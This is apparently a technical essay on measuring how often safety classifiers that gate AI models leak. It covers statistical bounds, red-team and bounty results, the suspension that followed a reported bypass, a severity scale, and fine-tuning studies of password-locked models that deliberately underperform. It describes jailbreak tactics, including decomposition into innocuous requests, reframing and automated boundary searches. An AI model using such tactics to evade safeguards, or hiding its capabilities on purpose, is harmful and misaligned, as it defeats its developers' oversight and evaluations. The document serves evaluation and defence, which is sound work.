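If a search opens the gate, the leakage it finds is a lower bound on the worst case, however crude the attack. A failed search bounds only its own success rate. It may have failed because the gate is strong, or because it had too few queries, its attacking model was weak or refused to help, or its score gave no guidance.

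An evaluator can rule out some of these explanations by running the same search, with the same budget, on a gate that she knows to be weak, as He and colleagues in effect did with their password locks. A better control is to plant a weakness in a copy of the gate under test and see whether the search finds it. If it does, the search can detect weaknesses of that kind, but otherwise its failure on the real gate means very little.

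Even good automated searches miss many successful attacks. In a selected set of prompt-injection scenarios from Nasr and colleagues' study, the automated search succeeded on 69% of the scenarios, while human competitors collectively succeeded on all of them. Evaluators who relied on the search alone would have judged nearly a third of the scenarios safe.

### Estimating failures that nobody has found

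Software testers have studied a similar problem for longer. In *fuzzing*, a program feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. After a long run without a crash, the tester wants to know the *residual risk*, the probability that the next input would reveal a new bug.

A standard tool for this comes from wartime codebreaking. According to The Fuzzing Book, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Applied to a gate, it works as follows. The evaluator makes n independent attempts and sorts the leaks into kinds, for example by the type of wording that caused them. If f₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once, the *Good-Turing estimate* of the probability that the next attempt leaks in a new way is

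$$
\hat m = \frac{f_1}{n}
$$

To see why, remove one attempt from the record and ask whether its result would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. It would have been new exactly when it was the only leak of its kind. The share of attempts for which this is true is f₁/n. More formally, if kind i has probability p_i, then

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} \ \ge\ \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}
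$$

The sum on the right is the expected probability of a new kind of leak after n attempts, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

Suppose 10,000 attempts produce 300 leaks of 25 kinds, eight of which occurred only once each. The leak rate is 3%, and the estimated probability that the next attempt produces a new kind of leak is 8/10,000, or 0.08%. If the developer blocks all 25 kinds without creating new weaknesses, the leak rate should fall to about 0.08%. The rule of three can't be used for this estimate because it applies only to tests with no leaks.

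The estimate needs an error margin. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a general one, due to McAllester and Ortiz. With 95% confidence, the true probability lies within

$$
\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{n}}
$$

of the estimate. For 10,000 attempts this is about five percentage points, which is far too wide to support a claim of 0.08%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful bound. Like the confidence sequence for leak rates, it holds at every moment of the test and works by betting. For each candidate value u, a gambler bets that new kinds of failure are appearing less often than u. Early bets do badly because new kinds of failure are common at the start of a test, so the method reserves part of the stake for a fresh bet at every attempt. Once new kinds of failure become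 rare, the recent bets grow and the method can reject high values of u. On records of real coding agents, the bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound calculated for a single stopping time fixed in advance.

Li and colleagues also extend the method to imperfect judges and to tasks drawn from a different but known distribution. The guarantee still covers only failures on tasks from the stated deployment distribution, not on new kinds of task that an attacker invents.

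When a test has produced no leaks, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate. Fuzzing researchers avoid this by counting something more common than crashes, such as the paths that inputs take through the program. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) explains that the probability of new behaviour of any kind is an upper bound on the probability of a new bug. In an example from *STADS* (2018), the estimated probability of a new path was 7 in a million after 12 hours of fuzzing and 0.8 in a million after a day, with no crashes in either period.

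An evaluator could apply Good-Turing estimation to a gate by counting kinds of response, as long as she would classify any leak as a new kind. This rarely helps when the attempts are independent, because the rule of three already bounds the leak rate directly. Ten thousand clean attempts give a bound of 0.03%. If one kind of response appeared only once among them, the Good-Turing estimate would be 0.01%, with a much larger margin of error.

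### When the search learns

All these estimates assume that the attempts are independent draws from one distribution. Modern fuzzers break this assumption because they keep each input that reaches new code and make further inputs from it, so the distribution changes with every discovery. Automated jailbreak searches also break it when they keep the best prompts and vary them.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error *adaptive bias*. As the search improves, it becomes more likely to find a particular bug, but the standard estimate still gives full weight to the early attempts, when the search was less likely to find it. Böhme and colleagues found that the estimators therefore systematically and substantially underestimate the risk. A tester who relied on them might need to run the search for orders of magnitude longer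 to reach the reported level of safety.

A jailbreak search can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the probability of a leak starts at one in ten million per attempt and jumps tenfold after every 2,500 attempts as the search improves. The first 10,000 attempts produce no leak about 76% of the time. If the evaluator stopped there, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.03%. But the next attempt would have a 0.1% chance of leaking, and 2,500 more attempts would have a 92% chance of producing at least one leak.

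Liyanage, Lee and colleagues note in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* that adaptive bias can make estimates systematically too high or too low. Lee and Böhme compared estimators on eight programs, using a fuzzer that learns as it goes. One existing estimator was too low by at least two orders of magnitude on every program, and by about 3.4 on average. Another was too high by 1.9 orders of magnitude, and their own improved version by 1.5. Overestimates waste testing time, but a leaky system looks safe when its leakage is underestimated. No correction has yet made these estimates accurate enough to certify a gate.

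### Searching on some tasks, measuring on others

A simpler remedy is to separate the search from the measurement. Before the attack begins, the evaluator randomly divides the tasks into a search set and a reserve. The search can adapt without restriction on the search set. The evaluator then freezes the resulting attack, which may be a prompt or a program that writes prompts, and runs it once on each reserve task. Because the frozen attack no longer adapts, the results are independent and the ordinary confidence intervals apply.

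The separation also removes the exaggeration that comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores. If 200 prompts each work on 10% of tasks, with independent errors, the best will typically score about 23% on a search set of 50 tasks but only around 10% on the reserve. If a frozen attack leaks on 60 of 500 reserve tasks, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true rate is at least about 9.7%. That figure is a lower bound on worst-case leakage for an attacker whose budget covers the whole search plus one query per task.

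Related tasks have to stay together, in either the search set or the held-out set. If the held-out set contains reworded versions of requests from the search set, a prompt overfitted to one request will appear to work in general.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) followed this pattern against the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The searches used 660,000 queries ($330) and 800,000 queries ($210), and the final measurement used questions that the search had not. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported that this attack evaded the classifiers on three Anthropic models for 92–100% of 25 prompts, with a capability loss below 5%. Even with 25 successes out of 25, the true rate could be as low as 86%, which is still more than adequate for a lower bound.

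If the frozen attack fails on the whole reserve, the evaluator has bounded only that attack's success rate. A real attacker would keep adapting to each new task. To bound the search's success rate, she has to treat a complete search as one attempt and repeat it on different tasks, with nothing carried over between runs. If 60 such searches all fail, she can say with 95% confidence that another run with the same budget would have less than about a 5% chance of succeeding on a similar task. At $330 a search, that would cost about $20,000. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 searches and cost about $1 million, and it would still apply only to that search program.

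## Human red-teaming of a deployed gate

Developers also pay people to attack their gates, because a person can abandon a method halfway through an attack and invent another, whereas a search program repeats one method. In a *bug bounty*, anyone the organiser admits can try, and whoever gets through earns a reward. An *expert red team* is a small group that works for a fee or, like the UK AI Security Institute, as part of a government. Bounties draw many people of unknown skill. The skills of a red team are known, and it keeps better records of its hours, but it seldom has more than a few weeks.

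### What the testers measure

The simplest result is the time to the first jailbreak. Many exercises end before anyone succeeds, and the hours spent in those exercises count too. Suppose five teams attack a gate for up to 100 hours each. One gets through after 30 hours, another after 70, and the other three never do. The two successes took 50 hours on average, but that average leaves out the 300 hours worked by the other three teams. If discoveries come at a constant rate, the best estimate of that rate is the number of jailbreaks divided by all the hours worked, which is 2/400, or one per 200 hours.

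A first jailbreak may work on one task or all of them, so testers also measure its breadth. They can keep the jailbreak unchanged and try it on tasks its finder never saw. If it works on 12 of 20, its breadth is about 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. Some jailbreaks get single answers out of a model but fail when the task needs a long series of actions.

Skill is the hardest of these to quantify. A jailbreak that a novice can copy from a web page is more dangerous than one that only its inventor can use. A useful record includes who found the jailbreak, what tools they built and how long a second person needs to reproduce it.

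The choice of tasks also affects what the results show. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the document of test results that accompanies a release), Anthropic says it picked offensive tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, such as exploiting a vulnerability or writing ransomware. When an attacker failed, the likely reason was therefore the gate rather than a lack of ability in the model. But success on such a task shows only that the attacker got past the gate, because an older model could have done the same work.

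### The bounty and demonstration of 2025

Fable 5's gate follows a design that Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. Anthropic first tested the design against human attackers in a bounty and published the results in 2025. Its 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make one jailbreak work on ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. In a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

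The two results are statistically compatible. Three thousand hours without a discovery are compatible with a rate of up to one discovery per 1,000 hours, which would produce three or four in the demonstration. Anthropic had also loosened the gate before the demonstration, because the bounty version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A bounty without a discovery is evidence about the version of the gate that people attacked.

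### How Fable 5's gate works

Fable 5's cybersecurity gate has two stages. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, screens all traffic. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second language model trained as a classifier, and their combined outputs determine whether the service blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, altered some to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and then repeatedly added attacks from its own automated red-teamers. It weighted the data towards long tasks in which the model uses tools, because it considers these the route to widespread abuse.

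On long tasks, the gate often triggers only after many turns. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, after an average of 27 turns, even though the attempts involved no effort to evade the safeguards. Counting only blocked tasks would miss any help the model gave before the block, so evaluators have to judge a leak on a long task by how far the attacker had got by then.

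### The tests before launch

Several groups attacked these safeguards before the release on 9 June 2026. The table gives the results from Anthropic's system card. Many of the testers worked on a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, not on Fable 5.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single offensive questions within hours, then several steps of some agentic tasks, but no reliable completion of long ones |
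| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five more on Boundary Point Jailbreaking | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, none universal |
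| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | None |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | None of the set tasks |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with harmful single requests |

The first and last rows concern the same launch safeguards and the same kind of request. Thirty published jailbreaks got nothing (last row), but the Institute's testers found a new one that worked within a few hours (first row). A developer who had tried only the published jailbreaks would have badly overestimated the gate. The testers then extended their jailbreak from single answers to tasks with several steps. The gate resisted longer on long tasks, as one would expect from a gate trained mainly on them.

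The Institute warned that its results were interim and that it had spent much of the time adapting its methods to long tasks. It asked readers not to use the hours to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind a conversation after a block, completed 5% of short, mostly simple tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its ordinary safeguards.

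Some attacks were harder for bounty participants than they would be for a real attacker. Participants had no API access to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. However, they could choose the system prompt and use other models, as long as the model under test did the key intellectual work. Both successes in the public bounty were on simpler tasks with legitimate uses, and each required a reframing specific to that task.

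### What 1,000 clean hours show

The public bounty gives enough information for a bound. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate λ per hour of work, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three with hours in place of attempts, and from that follows the most that a team working for h hours could hope for:

$$
\lambda_{95} \approx \frac{3}{T}, \qquad P(h) \le 1 - e^{-\lambda_{95}h} = 1 - 0.05^{\,h/T}
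$$

With T = 1,000, the bound is three discoveries per 1,000 hours. A team of equal skill with 200 hours could therefore have up to a 45% chance of making at least one discovery. If jailbreaks of any kind count, the two successes raise the bound to 6.3 per 1,000 hours.

| Hours available to a new team | Highest chance of a universal jailbreak | Highest chance of any jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
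| 40 | 11% | 22% |
| 200 | 45% | 72% |
| 500 | 78% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 99.8% |

These are upper limits at 95% confidence, so the true rate could be far lower. But to bring the limit for a 200-hour team down to 1%, a developer would need about 60,000 hours of red-teaming without a leak.

The 1,000-hour figure is rough because Anthropic inferred it from the number of attempts. The limit for a 200-hour team would be 70% if the real total was 500 hours and 26% if it was 2,000. There is much less evidence for Fable 5 itself. At the public bounty's pace of about 100 attempts an hour, the 2,000 private submissions would amount to about 20 hours. Even if each private submission took five times as long, the limit for a 200-hour team would be above 99%.

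The constant rate is the weakest assumption, because people learn. Suppose a person's rate of discovery after t hours is ct, so the chance of finding nothing in that time is e^(−ct²/2). If 100 people each worked ten hours in the bounty, their exponents add up to 5,000c, and a clean result limits c to 0.0006. At that limit, a team that works together for 200 hours has an exponent of 20,000c, or 12, and is almost certain to succeed. If one person had worked all 1,000 hours, the same calculation would limit the 200-hour team's chance of success to 11%. Because the limit depends on how the same total hours are divided, a bounty report should also include that division.

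The tests of Fable 5 suggest that red-teamers learn from their earlier attacks. The Institute developed its agentic jailbreak from its single-answer jailbreak. Trajectory Labs adapted an attack it had developed on an earlier version of the safeguards, and its five days do not include that earlier work. Professional red-teamers start with knowledge that a bounty participant has to acquire.

Skill also varies within a bounty. If only a tenth of the 1,000 hours came from people capable of finding a universal jailbreak, the bound for such people is 30 per 1,000 hours, and a team of them spending 200 hours could be almost certain to succeed. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand top experts for several days of continuous attack, a more modest expectation than the bounty figure suggests.

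Pay affects how long participants search and whether they report what they find. People leave a bounty when the reward looks out of reach, so many of the hours are spent before participants have learned much. Anthropic moved its private bounty to hourly pay partly to keep participants engaged. A criminal who expects to earn more from a working jailbreak than from any bounty has reason to persist longer. A participant who finds a jailbreak may also choose not to report it. If only half of all finders report, the upper bound on the discovery rate doubles to six per 1,000 hours, and the upper bound on a 200-hour team's chance of finding a jailbreak rises from 45% to 70%.

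Attackers outside a bounty also share what they find. Each published trick saves the next person some of the work, so hours spent by different people are not independent trials. The rate for attackers a year from now will depend on what others have published by then, which no test before release can measure.

### The Amazon report and the suspension

The first serious public challenge to Fable 5's gate was the Amazon researchers' report of a bypass, which reached the US government within three days of the model's release. Events then moved quickly, according to Anthropic:

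- On 12 June the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way of checking nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.
- On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
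- On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available again worldwide.

The government's response to the Amazon bypass was surprising, but the bypass itself was consistent with the bounty results. It opened a narrow range of behaviour, and the public bounty had already produced two narrow jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 hours of public probing in the model's first days would yield about 20 more.

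There is a reasonable case for that response. Fable 5 shares its weights with a model whose cyber capabilities Anthropic had described as the strongest in the world. A few successful outputs could have come from a harmless gap in the gate or from the beginnings of a universal jailbreak, and the outputs alone could not show which. The comparison with weaker models came during the following two weeks. Waiting for it would have left the model open, whereas the government could reverse a suspension. The form of the order is harder to defend as a remedy for a jailbreak, since an American attacker could have used the same prompt.

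Anthropic argued that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. It described the behaviour as borderline and said its classifiers blocked it out of caution, not because it was dangerous. This is a good argument about the outputs in the report but a weaker one about the bypass method.

The outside judgements of the safeguards that Anthropic published were favourable but not uniform. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The UK AI Security Institute, however, had obtained forbidden answers within hours and was still improving its attack at launch. These views are compatible if the gate stops nearly everyone but a few experts can get past it.

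People also disagree about whether finding vulnerabilities should count as harm. Anthropic cites a long-standing view among security professionals that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, and notes that the US government has taken the same position. It also concedes that attackers can build exploits from public reports. It therefore blocks the automatic writing of exploits and the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but does not try to block all vulnerability finding.

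The suspension ended with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) gives the same figure. How well the classifier stops a persistent attacker depends on whether the remaining failures are random or tied to particular wordings. Anthropic adds that the information in the few cases that pass may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

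The classifier added little security if Anthropic was right that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous, but it immediately flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### The safety margin and its price

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block two of them: prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as exploit development. The other two are low-risk dual uses, which lean towards defence, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches. The classifiers also block a large fraction of the low-risk requests and some of the benign ones. Anthropic calls this additional blocking the *safety margin*, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

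The margin makes jailbreaks less useful. An attacker who disguises a request slightly may get past the outer edge of the gate but obtain only something harmless. Anthropic classes the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor ones of this kind. An attacker must go further to find a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, or a universal one.

A simple model illustrates the drawback of the margin. Suppose a classifier scores every request, and the service blocks those that score above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of harmful requests one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can reword a harmful request to lower its score by 2.

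| Classifier and threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Plain harmful requests missed | Reworded harmful requests missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, threshold 2.5 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 69% |
| Original, threshold 1.67 | 4.7% | 1.0% | 37% |
| Better (harmful scores centred on 5), threshold 2.67 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 37% |

Lowering the threshold nearly halves the attacker's success but blocks almost eight times as many harmless requests. A better classifier achieves the same security without that increase in false alarms, so the trade-off between the margin and false alarms depends on the classifier.

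Most people such a gate interrupts are honest, because most users are. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions at launch. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the gate caught every one, it would interrupt about 500 sessions to stop one attacker. Some of the others would be professionals asking for help that the policy reserves for vetted users, and the rest would be false alarms.

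Benchmarks also show how much the gate lowers performance. After Fable 5's return in July, users complained that it had become less capable. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recounts that an outside benchmarking group traced the change to a classifier that was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, while the weights had stayed the same. For the next version, Anthropic published the scores of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side. Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber safeguards triggered on tasks unrelated to security. The two models have identical weights, so the gap isolates the gate's effect on that test.

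Whether the gate is too restrictive depends on the alternative. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi argues that the realistic alternative to being sent back to Opus 4.8 in 5% of cases was using it in all of them, since Anthropic would not have released Mythos 5 to the public. This is persuasive for the average user, but less so for a defender whose whole job falls within the 5% and who gains little from having a better model for other work.

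### Fable 5.1 and a moving boundary

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a gate that now lets anyone use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks searches for them in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin because the model was more capable, yet expected far fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had produced at launch. The narrower policy explains part of the expected drop, because the gate no longer has to block source-code searches.

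The change also affects how anyone counts leaks. If the Amazon researchers gave Fable 5 source code, much of what their method extracted in June would have been permitted in September. A fall in the number of reported jailbreaks between the versions could come from a stronger gate or from a shorter list of forbidden behaviours. To compare the versions, an evaluator has to judge both sets of outputs by the same policy.

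Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. They found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. By the earlier formula, 74 hours without a success is consistent with a rate of up to 40 successes per 1,000 hours, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether a team with 200 hours would succeed.

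The testers reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and classed one as permitted patching. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as a fix and a test for it, and never showed the model the target or the goal. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one by having a weaker model put the pieces together or write the part that aimed the attack.

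These four sessions are decomposition attacks, in which each answer from Fable 5.1 complied with the policy but the attacker still ended up with an exploit. Anthropic expects that less capable models would achieve comparable results unaided. That is plausible for flaws as well known as Log4Shell, which affected widely used logging software in 2021, but it is not a measured result. Giving the same testers the same number of hours with the weaker model alone, as a control, would settle the question.

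The other tests found little. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts without obtaining anything an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan extracted useful information on two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. In Anthropic's internal test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

Anthropic summarises these findings by saying it has no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. At the end of June it had made the stronger claim that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, so a universal jailbreak that only a few experts knew and could use might not count as critical.

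Fable 5.2 succeeded this version on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which one underlying model has cybersecurity and biology safeguards on its public version. The hours of testing on Fable 5.1 don't automatically count as evidence about Fable 5.2, because a probe trained on one model's hidden states does not fit another's.

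### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute over the Amazon report was mainly about how much the bypass mattered, and nobody had an agreed way of answering. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
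- *Breadth* is the number of distinct targets and tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

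The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if no repair was possible in the near term. A score of 0 for capability gain ends the process at CJS-0, regardless of the other criteria.

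Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, even if the model behaved identically, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

By this standard, the outputs in the Amazon report would score at or near 0 for capability gain if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The standard's weakness is that assessors score what a technique has produced so far, so a bypass tried only on easy tasks can get a low rating and later turn out to work on hard ones.

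A severity score supplements a leak probability by distinguishing failures that the probability treats as equal. Let W_j be the worst-case probability that an attacker within the stated budget finds a jailbreak of level j or higher, and let H_j be the harm at level j, with H₀ = 0. The expected harm from the worst jailbreak he finds is then at most

$$
\sum_{j=1}^{4} (H_j - H_{j-1})\,W_j
$$

If each level is five times as harmful as the one below, the four levels have harms of 1, 5, 25 and 125. A gate with a 50% chance of a CJS-1 jailbreak and no chance of anything worse then has an expected harm of 0.5. A gate with a 1% chance of a CJS-4 jailbreak and no other weakness has an expected harm of 1.25. The second gate leaks a fiftieth as often, but its expected harm is higher. The factor of five is an assumption, since Anthropic gives no number, and a factor of three would reverse the order.

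Discoverability and W_j both reflect how hard a jailbreak is to find, since W_j includes the search in the attacker's budget, so multiplying them in the formula counts that difficulty twice. Ease of weaponisation overlaps with W_j in the same way if the budget also covers turning the technique into an attack. For a forecast before release, an evaluator should therefore grade severity by capability gain and breadth, and account for effort only in the attack budget. All four criteria make sense once somebody has found a jailbreak and the developer has to decide how fast to respond. The developer then has to keep the rating up to date, because a technique's discoverability score can rise from 0 to the maximum within a day if its finder posts it.

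## Fine-tuning as a test of what the gate conceals

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. Where customers can train a private copy of the model, or anyone can download its weights, fine-tuning is one of the possible attacks, and its success counts towards worst-case leakage at that level of access. Evaluators can also use it as a stress test where users can only send prompts. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue for testing language models with changes to the weights or hidden states that no chat user could make, much as engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load.

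Unlike a prompt search, the stress test doesn't depend on anyone finding the right wording. If a few steps of training bring the behaviour out, it was either already in the weights or very easy to add, and some undiscovered prompt may bring it out too. The inference about prompts is a conjecture that experiments only partly support. The test covers only the part of the gate that is in the weights, so it doesn't measure how often separate classifiers like Fable 5's miss a request.

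### The password-locked study

Naturally hidden abilities are hard to study, because few are known and nobody can say how much a model is hiding. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, instead hid abilities of known size and then tried to recover them without the password. They trained each model on a mixture of two kinds of example:

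$$
D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : x \sim \mathcal{D},\ y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\} \,\cup\, \{(k + x + k,\ y) : x \sim \mathcal{D},\ y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}
$$

Here x is a problem, y is the answer to imitate, and k is the password, which appears before and after the problem. The answers come from a strong model, π_strong, when the password is present and from a weak model, π_weak, otherwise. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" A fifth of the examples with weak answers had no password, and the rest had a wrong one, such as a remark about swordfish or the opening moves of a chess game.

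| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Demonstrations for recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining a bug | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

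On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance if training repeated it many times, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full solution carries more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

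The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, outperformed it but often stayed far below their performance with the password, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the bug explanations, answers from π_strong closed the gap, but the reference answers left a large one, probably because the locked model could not imitate them well.

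Recovery also spread beyond the demonstrated problems. After 512 demonstrations from one branch or difficulty level of mathematics, the models did as well on the others as if the demonstrations had covered everything. In a model with both code and mathematics locked, training on either one unlocked the other. Transfer between MMLU subjects was good but less even. Most of this still held when every topic had its own password, so separate passwords may not stop an attacker who can train the model from unlocking one topic by training on another. However, the locks with several passwords were weaker before fine-tuning, especially where topics were hard to tell apart.

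The condition can also be the language and notation of a problem, rather than a password. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to do mathematics well in English and badly in Spanish with a different notation, and fine-tuning on a few examples restored the Spanish performance just as easily.

One objection is that the locks were added to finished models with only a little training. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers of 18 million parameters on a toy task of applying simple functions to lists of numbers. Models locked from the start of training did unlock, but they took two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards. The difference is modest, though the models were very small. None of the locked models was specially trained to resist jailbreaks, so the study is a much better test of elicitation methods than of what a determined developer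 could build.

### Elicitation with a score but no demonstrations

An evaluator may recognise a good answer without being able to write one. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. Greenblatt and colleagues used several versions of this method. In the simplest, *expert iteration*, the locked model attempted 640 problems and they trained it on the best 64 attempts, repeating the process 50 times.

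Expert iteration and a related method recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and bug explanations. They worked much less well for mathematics, because the weak model that the locked one imitated hardly ever solved a problem, and the method can only reinforce correct answers that the model produces. If 1% of attempts are right, each round of 640 contains about six correct answers, but if one in 100,000 is right, all 50 rounds together have a 27% chance of containing any. When a model was locked to produce random tokens, there was almost nothing to reinforce. Training on a few demonstrations of middling quality before reinforcement learning often reached high performance faster than reinforcement learning alone.

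In this experiment, the gate's vulnerability to attack therefore depended on how well it imitated incompetence. A gate that imitates a passable student still gives some correct answers that can be used in training, while one that always refuses may give none.

### Locks hardened by circuit-breaking

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) added a harder kind of lock called *circuit-breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its hidden states on chosen requests so that it can't answer coherently. A model with an ordinary password lock gives a plausible but weak answer instead. According to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on demonstrations, and found that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

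A later test on the same locked models had different results. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompting methods with several ways of changing the weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two versions of Mistral, each locked in both ways. The training results are averages of five runs.

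| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
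| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt beat the better form of ordinary fine-tuning by 19 and 30 points. An evaluator who relied on fine-tuning for a cautious estimate would have badly underestimated what the models could do. Circuit-breaking hardened the instruct model, and no method reached 40% on it. On the base model, however, supplying the start of the answer worked better than any training.

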